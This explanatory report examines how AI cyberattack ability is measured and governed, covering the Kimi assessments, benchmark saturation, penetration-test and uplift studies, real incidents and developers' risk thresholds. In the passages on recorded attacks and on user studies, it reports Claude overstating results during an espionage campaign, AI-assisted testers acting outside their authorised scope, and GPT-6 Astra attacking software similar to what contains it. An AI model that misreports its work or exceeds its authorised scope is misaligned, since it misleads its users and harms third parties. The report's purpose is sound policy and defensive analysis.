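The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI shows how these figures work in practice. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. The two institutes published their results on July 23. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The average ExploitBench score for the leading American models in the table comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and the results on full exploits for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models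 by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

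CAISI calculates the ExploitBench score as the share of available milestones that a model reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% by making partial progress on many flaws, but it did not gain full control on any.

NIST does not name the leading American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The leading models' 76% average is higher than all three scores, so the comparison group must have included newer models or stronger versions. Against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 would have trailed by about six to nine points instead of 44. The two sets of results may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. Even so, the gap clearly depends on which American models one chooses.

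### How much ten attempts can show

One complete attack in ten attempts looks very different from six in ten. A 95% interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with each result. The intervals below use the standard exact method for counts of successes.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3 on The Last Ones) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 of 10 (a leading US model) | 26% to 88% |
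| 7 of 10 (a leading US model) | 35% to 93% |
| 0 of 41 (Kimi K3, full exploits) | 0% to 9% |
| 20 of 41 (leading US average, treated as one model) | 33% to 65% |

The interval for Kimi K3 overlaps with those for both American models. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 35%, it would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 9% of the time. An official therefore cannot conclude from one success in ten that the model would nearly always fail.

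The models may still differ even though their intervals overlap. If two models had the same true success rate, a split as uneven as one success against six would occur about 6% of the time, and one against seven about 2%. The completed attacks are moderate evidence that Kimi K3 was weaker. The results on full exploits are much stronger evidence, because the intervals for 0 of 41 and 20 of 41 are far apart. The average number of steps also supports the ranking, since it includes information from the failed attempts.

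More runs would have narrowed the intervals. Ten successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of about 5% to 18%, and 60 would give one of about 50% to 70%. At the $85 a run that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, 100 runs would cost $8,500, which is small compared with the damage from a wrong decision about a model that can't be withdrawn after release.

Kimi K3's position on CAISI's common scale is less certain than its ExploitBench score because CAISI based the position on that test alone, rather than on several kinds of test as it did for the other models. NIST warns that Kimi K3's interval is wider for this reason. But the wider interval mostly reflects the small number of tasks, and does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at exploiting a browser engine. If CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 only on ExploitBench, it would have placed the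 model well below Mythos Preview and missed its strong results on the puzzles.

### How officials and the press described the results

The official summary first states that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest leading models. Further down, NIST reports that Kimi K3, once it had initial access, could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, which only a few earlier models could do. The comparison with leading models matters most to people who follow the competition between American and Chinese companies, but the second finding matters more to a small firm, because its safety depends on what attackers can do to its network and hardly at all on which country leads.

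Shen wrote that Kimi K3 "trails far behind" and that the research challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. The article calls 32.2% the model's "overall score", but it is the score on a single benchmark. The results on The Last Ones are less reassuring. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, slightly more than the 16 AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier, and fewer than the 22 it had reported for Mythos Preview in April. By AISI's matching method, that suggests a lag of somewhat less than five months. The leading models are improving so fast that a model can be less than five months behind them and still be far less capable.

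The Decoder reported the main results accurately but stated that 400 points mean "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task", when it is the odds that increase tenfold. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task cannot become ten times as likely to solve it. If the weaker model solves a task 90% of the time, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it about 99% of the time.

The same article suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few answers to them would have been available to copy. The explanation is plausible, but the test results cannot confirm it, because a developer that had put more effort into general programming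 than into exploits could have produced the same pattern.

By December the headlines had reversed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attacks on one of these ranges and Mythos 5 completed two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These numbers are too small to show which model is better, or to rule out a considerable difference between them.

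AISI concluded that the gap between Chinese and American models had broadly held, although the headlines alone would suggest that Chinese models had caught up in five months. The July comparison was with the newest American models, but the December one was with a model from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November, four to five months after that model. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models had already beaten.

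The December result shows that open-weight models kept pace through a period of very fast progress. In July, AISI had warned that its estimate of their lag could not predict whether they would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's leading closed models in 2027. Adding a lag of four to seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra's mid-November release gives a date between mid-March and mid-June.

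Moonshot's statement about the model shows why governments need such measurements. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities. Six weeks later, AISI found that the model matched Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks. Moonshot may have weakened the model, but an official who took the announcement as evidence of low risk would have been mistaken.

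### Saturation

All these figures become unreliable as models approach the maximum score, and time horizons do so first. If a model succeeds at every task, its success rate never falls to 50% or 80% over the range of task lengths tested. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, so a model that solves every task might have an 80% horizon of 15 hours or 500 hours.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. It keeps the limit, along with simple agent software, so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI can therefore publish a horizon only because it restricts the models, and that figure understates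 what a well-funded attacker could do.

This happened just as the figure was becoming most useful. Suppose a government had decided to act when the 80% horizon reached 40 hours, a full working week. Doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would grow from 12 to 40 hours in about eight months. During that time, officials would have known only that it was above 12 hours, not whether it was close to the threshold or already past it.

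Other tests have also become outdated. In December 2025, CAISI was still using Cybench and CVE-Bench to compare models, and reported GPT-5 scores of 73.5% and 65.6%. By July 2026, it listed both as "historical benchmarks". ExploitBench replaced them as a leading test but was itself saturated by September. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

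A saturated test also makes a lagging model appear to catch up. In CAISI's December results on Cybench, GPT-5 led Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by 33.5 percentage points. When Kassianik and colleagues later ran newer models on the same puzzles, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Flash by less than eight points. The testers, models and conditions differed, but the gap was smaller partly because GPT-5.5 was only six points short of a perfect score. On ExploitBench, which was not yet saturated in July, the leading American models were still 44 points ahead of Kimi K3.

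The remedy is to add harder tasks before models solve all the old ones, and the work this takes depends on which figure is used. A time horizon requires measuring or estimating how long experts take to complete the tasks. Timing three experts on each of ten 40-hour tasks would require 1,200 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts might fail. Item response theory doesn't require human times. It can link a new test to an old one as long as enough models have taken both and solved some but not all of the tasks. Testers should therefore run each new benchmark on current models while their scores on the old one still differ.

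## Checking test scores against real attacks

A higher test score means more danger only if three things are true. The test has to measure the skill it is meant to measure, which it doesn't if the answers were in the model's training data. The skill has to carry over to real systems, which are larger and messier than test systems. And using the skill on real systems has to change what attackers achieve, which it won't if they already get in by easier means.

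### Agents and professionals on a live network

The best public evidence on the second point comes from a penetration test, in which an organisation lets people attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten security professionals and several AI agents attacked a large research university's live computer-science network, which had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. Participants had a student's access rights. The professionals each received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours.

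The researchers tested six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many sub-agents and checks findings before it submits them. They ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 alone and once with a mixture of models, and counted only the work from the first ten hours of each run. They gave each valid finding points for its severity and technical difficulty.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score | Place |
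|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

The other three agents found nothing. One stalled early and two refused the task. The same underlying models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS, so a model's refusal in one kind of agent software is weak evidence that it is safe in another.

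The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals on the combined score. It would have come third on either the number of valid findings or technical difficulty alone, so its strong result does not depend much on how the entries were scored.

ARTEMIS's reports were less reliable than the professionals'. Two of its 11 findings were false, as were five of the 11 from the GPT-5 version. The ten professionals together submitted 71 findings, two of which were false. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page.

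The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour, is for the version of the agent that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. At these rates, ten hours' work costs about $66 per valid finding for the better version, $30 for the cheaper one and $87 for the average professional. The agents' costs leave out the researcher who watched them the whole time. A company testing its own network would probably want to pay for that supervision, but a criminal would not.

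ARTEMIS was poor at using graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported only minor faults in the same system. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best professionals used the weaknesses they found to get further into the network.

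### How well a benchmark predicted the result

Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on the Cybench puzzles. It solved 48.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-5 in the simpler CyAgent software, a difference they attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 came seventh and CyAgent with GPT-5 came last. The Cybench scores did not reflect that gap, probably because a short puzzle does not require an agent to plan and keep track of hours of work.

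The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty seems to have been recognising what to look for, since it could usually do the rest. Benchmarks that give the model a known flaw, such as ExploitBench, don't test that skill. Their scores may better indicate what a model can do for a skilled attacker who points it at a target than what it can do alone.

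*Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, from Gray Swan, whose staff co-wrote the study, concludes that poor results on other tests do not necessarily mean poor real-world performance. That is a fair reading, but the study had its own limits. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. With ten professionals and one run of each agent, the exact ranking could easily have been different.

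The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones have improved where ARTEMIS was weakest. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in tests by XBOW, which makes an automated penetration-testing tool, GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 also did better without a program's source code, which outside attackers often lack, than GPT-5 did with it. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardened Zero Energy range in every attempt. Current models would probably do better on the university network than ARTEMIS did, but measuring the difference would require repeating the study.

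### Whether people achieve more with AI

An agent's results do not measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Few controlled studies of this uplift are public, and the two most informative ones had very different results.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND carried out for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete, each with several steps. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects of AI access were not statistically significant.

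On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either. AI helped mainly at the start, where it seems to have given novices basic skills or the motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused.

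The trial could easily have missed a moderate uplift, so "not significant" does not mean there was none. With about 78 people in each half and completion rates near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 16 percentage points. That range would be wider for comparisons within a single skill group, which involve fewer people. The trial is still decent evidence against a very large effect from the 2025 chatbots.

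Newer agents soon made its result outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

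No novices took part in this second study, so it did not measure uplift directly. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is reasonable. Some of the times and costs may be too low, however, because one model built on what a different model had left on the target. RAND published the trial three months after Opus 4.6 came out, so an official who read the trial in May would have learned about tools that attackers had already replaced.

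The other controlled study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recruited 40 people, paired them by experience of penetration testing, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI agent, Claude Code running a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical copy of a simulated network. Only the network's outer zone was reachable from outside. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

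| Result | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Score | 66 on average | 27 on average | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the authorised area | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

The AI-assisted person scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 against 3 on the internal network would occur only about three times in a thousand. Still, someone working without AI got the highest individual score, and the unassisted group found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found.

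The result for the internal network matters most for policy. The agent alone scored higher than the average assisted person but never got into the network. A government that tested only the agent would have reported that the model could not get in, although most of the people who used it did. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 human interventions, and in nearly half of them the person told the agent what to do next. This supports Booz Allen's view that a model able to complete only part of an intrusion can still save an attacker time and expertise.

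It is unclear whether beginners or experts gain more from AI. The RAND trial suggested larger gains for novices, but evidence from hacking competitions suggests that experts gain more. The training platform Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over 36 challenges. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts in a live contest wrote detailed instructions, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors, which may explain the gap. The experts' advantage may shrink because, as the second RAND study suggests, agents are coming to need less instruction.

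### What recorded attacks add

Records of attacks on real victims have no control group, so they cannot show what the attackers would have achieved without AI. They also include only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got into "a handful" of them, or about one in six if that means five. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example the AI worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

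Claude also overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check what it told them. ARTEMIS made similar mistakes on the university network. A test that reveals the same weakness as a real attack is probably measuring something that also affects real attacks.

The case is weaker evidence about how much harm AI added. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff and no AI. The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did, not the share of the damage it caused. Anthropic is also reporting on misuse of its own product and can see only what happened on its own service.

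The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, addressed the subject in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026). The report gives two examples from industry reports. In one, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to get into devices that lacked a second login check.

This closely resembles a campaign that Amazon described the same month. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in under six weeks. The attacker used no new flaws and had little success against well-protected systems. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that Amazon believed the attacker was one person or a small group with limited technical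 ability. The AI apparently let the attacker reach many more targets without making the techniques any more advanced, so a benchmark of difficult exploits would have missed this danger.

GAO's second example, from June 2026, is a laboratory where an attacker's AI agents tested malicious software against security products to make the software harder to detect. GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress on evasion in Irregular's tests may be less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker can let agents try repeatedly before attacking a victim. But GAO describes work in test environments, so this example is evidence that the attacker was preparing and doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

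A case from November 2026 most closely resembles what a benchmark tests. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack with no human involvement at any stage. The victims appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites. The attackers' system turned newly published patches for common software into exploits. ExploitBench tests the same general ability, though on a much harder target. The case shows that attackers now use this ability, but it doesn't show that a model with twice the score would produce twice as many victims.

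### Old flaws and cheaper attacks

Some security specialists doubt that advanced hacking ability makes much difference to ordinary crime. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are several years old, so most have no reason to pay for an AI model to find new ones. Sanabria adds that real attacks are usually much simpler than capture-the-flag tasks, and that benchmarks tend to leave out costs and active defenders.

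The Amazon case and the espionage campaign both fit this argument well. Anthropic found that the group behind the campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools. If a model gets better at something criminals rarely need, its score can rise a lot with little effect on the number of victims.

One part of the argument now looks out of date. Sanabria wrote in September that the use of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, had not increased. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count includes every exploited zero-day, whether or not AI helped find it, and August is only one month. The rise is an early sign that zero-days are becoming more important, and officials should watch whether it lasts.

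The stronger reply is that even if AI only repeats old techniques, it can lower the cost of attacks enough to make them worthwhile against people who were not worth the trouble before. Suppose an attempted break-in cost as much as a narrow task did in AISI's tests ($12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro) and each success earned $500. The attacker would break even at one success in 40 attempts with Claude Opus 4.5, or one in about 1,800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

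Johnson reports that cheap models have only recently become good enough for this. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that six months earlier an open model given a long task "would just get lost." Now users can run such models many times and sometimes get better results than with a leading model. XBOW benefits from demand for automated testing, but its claim agrees with AISI's findings on open-weight models. Governments that measure cost per success should therefore include the cheapest capable model.

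### Which side gains

Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers, so a score for attack skill does not show which side benefits. GAO says defenders already use AI to search source code for vulnerabilities and to analyse network traffic. It also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody repairs them. In an experiment Johnson describes, Anthropic's agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while a coordinated team found 266 using about four times as many tokens. That is an average of nearly 18 per project, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. An AI-written repair may also look right but leave the flaw open. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted repairs, multiplies a patch's score on ordinary tests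 by its score on removing the flaw, so a patch that leaves the flaw open scores zero.

How quickly a company installs updates matters just as much. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to turn a published repair into an exploit from 14 days to two. A company that installs updates after 30 days would be exposed for 28 days instead of 16, while one that installs them within a day would be safe from this kind of attack in both cases.

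Mistakes also matter more for defenders than for attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the need for reliability among defenders' disadvantages. In the study by Yu and colleagues, for example, people with AI took 505 actions outside the area they had permission to test, compared with eight by people without it. Four participants accounted for most of the 505, but the problem was common in the rest of the group too. Attacking the wrong company's computer is a serious problem for a professional but not for a criminal, so attackers can give an unreliable agent more freedom than defenders can.

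Defenders also have advantages, since they can inspect their own source code, test software before releasing it, and receive a powerful model before the public does. There is much less evidence about how far AI improves their everyday work. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a trial in which 45 security analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine tasks. This shows that analysts will use such a tool, but not whether it helps them stop more attacks. Nobody can yet reliably work out from figures like these whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

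### What officials can do with the evidence

The evidence is strong enough to justify warnings and to track trends, because abilities that appear in tests also appear in real attacks, sometimes within months. But the warnings should reflect how attackers get in. After the Amazon case, advice to replace weak passwords and add a second login check would have protected more organisations than advice about browser exploits.

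It is a reasonable precaution to give defenders early access to a strong model and limit who else can use it without safeguards, though nobody has shown how many attacks this would prevent. The limits would probably do more against attackers who need new exploits than against those who guess passwords with a cheap open-weight model. Governments should review the limits when comparable open-weight models appear.

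The evidence does not support clearing a model just because an agent using it failed a test without human help. Testers should also test what skilled people can do with the model.

Test scores also can't be converted directly into forecasts of damage, because no public data set links models' scores to numbers of victims. People who model the risk have to use expert judgement instead. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity, and they want regulators to require developers to report uplift. Both proposals are sensible, but uplift studies will have to be much faster. The RAND trial began in September 2025, and its results were published the following May. A small trial of current agents, with results within weeks, would be more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, even if the margins of error were wider.

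## Setting a threshold and deciding what follows from it

No formula turns a test score into a forecast of damage, so someone has to decide which level of ability calls for action. The simplest way is to set a cut-off score, as OpenAI does for some biology tests. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, it set an "indicative threshold" of 0.60 on a test of how well a model predicts the effects of small changes to a protein. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such thresholds as difficult to set and gives none for hacking. For hacking, OpenAI considers benchmark scores and expert tests together and judges whether the model meets a written definition.

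The threshold should be set below the dangerous level of ability, because safeguards take time to build and tests often understate ability. Suppose the danger begins when a model's 80% time horizon reaches 40 hours, horizons double every 4.7 months, and safeguards take three months to build. Work on the safeguards must then start when the horizon is about 26 hours. If the tests capture only half of the true horizon, the measured horizon will be 13 hours when work must start. The longest of AISI's narrow tasks takes an expert 12 hours, so those tests could barely detect that it was time to start.

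### The companies' thresholds

The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. The wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind dates from early 2026, when it appeared in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body for companies that develop advanced models.

| Company and level | What the model can do |
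|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove the obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets |
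| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The same test result can count differently under each definition. Given only a goal, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network in every attempt. That fits the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition fairly well. It doesn't show whether the model meets Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on how much harm attackers would do with the model. The result matches one of Meta's thresholds even more closely, the automated takeover of a fully patched company network that follows best practice. But Zero Energy's software updates were at least two months old, and the models started with some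 internal access.

OpenAI's definition of Critical stayed essentially the same between January and September 2026, but the evidence used to apply it changed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. It replaced them with four public benchmarks and two internal ones, alongside expert tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are sufficient. A model at the Critical level needs extra safeguards during development as well as before release.

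The consequences of reaching Anthropic's cyber threshold are less clear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from UC Berkeley, lists no risk level for the threshold, and the threshold's wording mentions no action. Anthropic has nonetheless limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. According to the white paper, a separate Anthropic document sorts AI-enabled attacks into tiers, partly by how new, persistent and automated they are.

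### Why the lines are hard to draw

The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies' thresholds describe either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or one that carries out whole attacks alone. Several thresholds of the first kind require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what those words mean. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether the novices' 18-point gain on the easiest attack in the RAND trial was significant, without either breaking its own policy.

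Words such as "hardened" cause the same problem, since the Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. The Forum also observes that companies' thresholds rarely cover highly skilled, well-funded attackers. This gap is serious because a state-sponsored group was behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025. There is also no settled way to count small gains spread across many attackers. The person or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls did nothing technically new, so a threshold for advanced ability would not have covered that attack.

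The Forum compares four kinds of threshold:

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power went into training | More computing does not always mean more danger |
| Capability | What the model can do | Tests may not measure the abilities most closely linked to harm |
| Outcome | Whether the model makes a specified harmful event possible | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
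| Risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | Nobody can estimate future risks reliably |

Most companies use capability thresholds for hacking. The Forum suggests using computing power to decide which models need a close look, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its ability has changed materially. This is practical, but the reference model has to stay the same long enough for gradual gains to show. If a company compares each release only with the previous one, five releases that each lengthen the time horizon by 30% will increase it to 3.7 times its original length, even though no single release may look like a material change.

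### Two ways to base a threshold on harm

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind proposed a method based on how much effort AI could save attackers. Its researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical attack patterns. They looked for the stages that take attackers the most effort, since AI could save them the most there, and then wrote 50 test tasks covering different stages.

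For example, suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, 60 of them spent building an exploit. A model that cuts this stage by 90% reduces the total to 46 hours. If the exploit takes only five hours, the same model reduces the total to 95.5 hours. The model's benchmark score would be the same in both cases, but it would save the attacker much time only in the first.

The method therefore requires data on the resources each stage of a real attack takes, which stage makes attackers give up, and the resources a model needs to complete that stage. Benchmarks supply only the last of these, and mainly for finding and exploiting flaws. Firms that investigate break-ins have some of the other data. Google could draw on its own threat-intelligence records, which most governments could not match. Even those records are better evidence of where attackers try to use AI than of how much it saves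 them.

The Berkeley white paper instead proposes that analysts estimate the probability of harm with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked factors in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. Analysts revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. The paper's example is phishing, where an attacker tricks people with false messages. The factors include how convincing and well targeted AI-written messages are, how many an attacker can send, and how well AI-based defences can stop them.

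A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how a threshold could work. Suppose 1,000 groups want to carry out a certain attack, 5% of them have the skill to try, and 20% of those succeed, which makes 10 successful attacks. A new model raises the success rate to 25% and the share of groups able to try to somewhere between 6% and 20%, so the expected number of successful attacks rises to between 15 and 50. If the government's limit is 20, the expected number exceeds it if more than 8% of the groups can try. Officials would then have to decide how likely that must be before they act.

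A benchmark could help estimate the 25%, and an uplift trial could help estimate the share of groups able to try, but neither can show how many groups want to attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* treats benchmarks as one input among several and does not propose a definitive threshold. The main advantage of its approach is that every assumption is visible, so a company and a regulator can find exactly where they disagree, but the main danger is that a precise-looking result may rest on guesses.

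Governments cannot yet use either method to decide whether a company may release a model next week, because too much data is missing. The methods are more useful for choosing which abilities need a threshold. If avoiding detection is the hardest step for most criminals, a threshold for exploit development alone will apply to the wrong ability.

### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with its highest cyber rating, Critical. Most of the detailed public evidence about how OpenAI applies that rating concerns the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was the first to receive it. The August entry in the table comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

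| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for hacking |
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
| 10–13 November | AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical |
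| 1 December | AISI published its results |

The expert tests of GPT-6 Astra provided the most direct evidence. OpenAI's specialists supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. The model broke out of a hardened browser after 29 hours. The specialists found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, the model gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

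OpenAI also reported results from a new internal test in which a model attacks software similar to what the company uses to contain its own systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

The system card also defines the ExploitBench percentage, which OpenAI's launch announcement did not explain. A task gets full credit if any of five attempts achieves arbitrary code execution. Otherwise, it scores the fraction of the 16 milestones reached. GPT-6 Astra's 100% therefore means it achieved arbitrary code execution on all 41 tasks. But on at least one task it did so by recalling a different published flaw, so the score partly reflects recall.

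These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but whether they meet the definition is a matter of judgement. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which was reasonable given how much damage underestimating the model could do.

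In August, before GPT-6 Astra had a final rating, OpenAI could not rule out Critical, so it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. It also isolated test environments, strengthened the protection of the model's parameters and monitored every use in which the model could act as an agent. When testers cannot tell whether a model is above a threshold, a government could likewise treat it as above the threshold until better evidence arrives.

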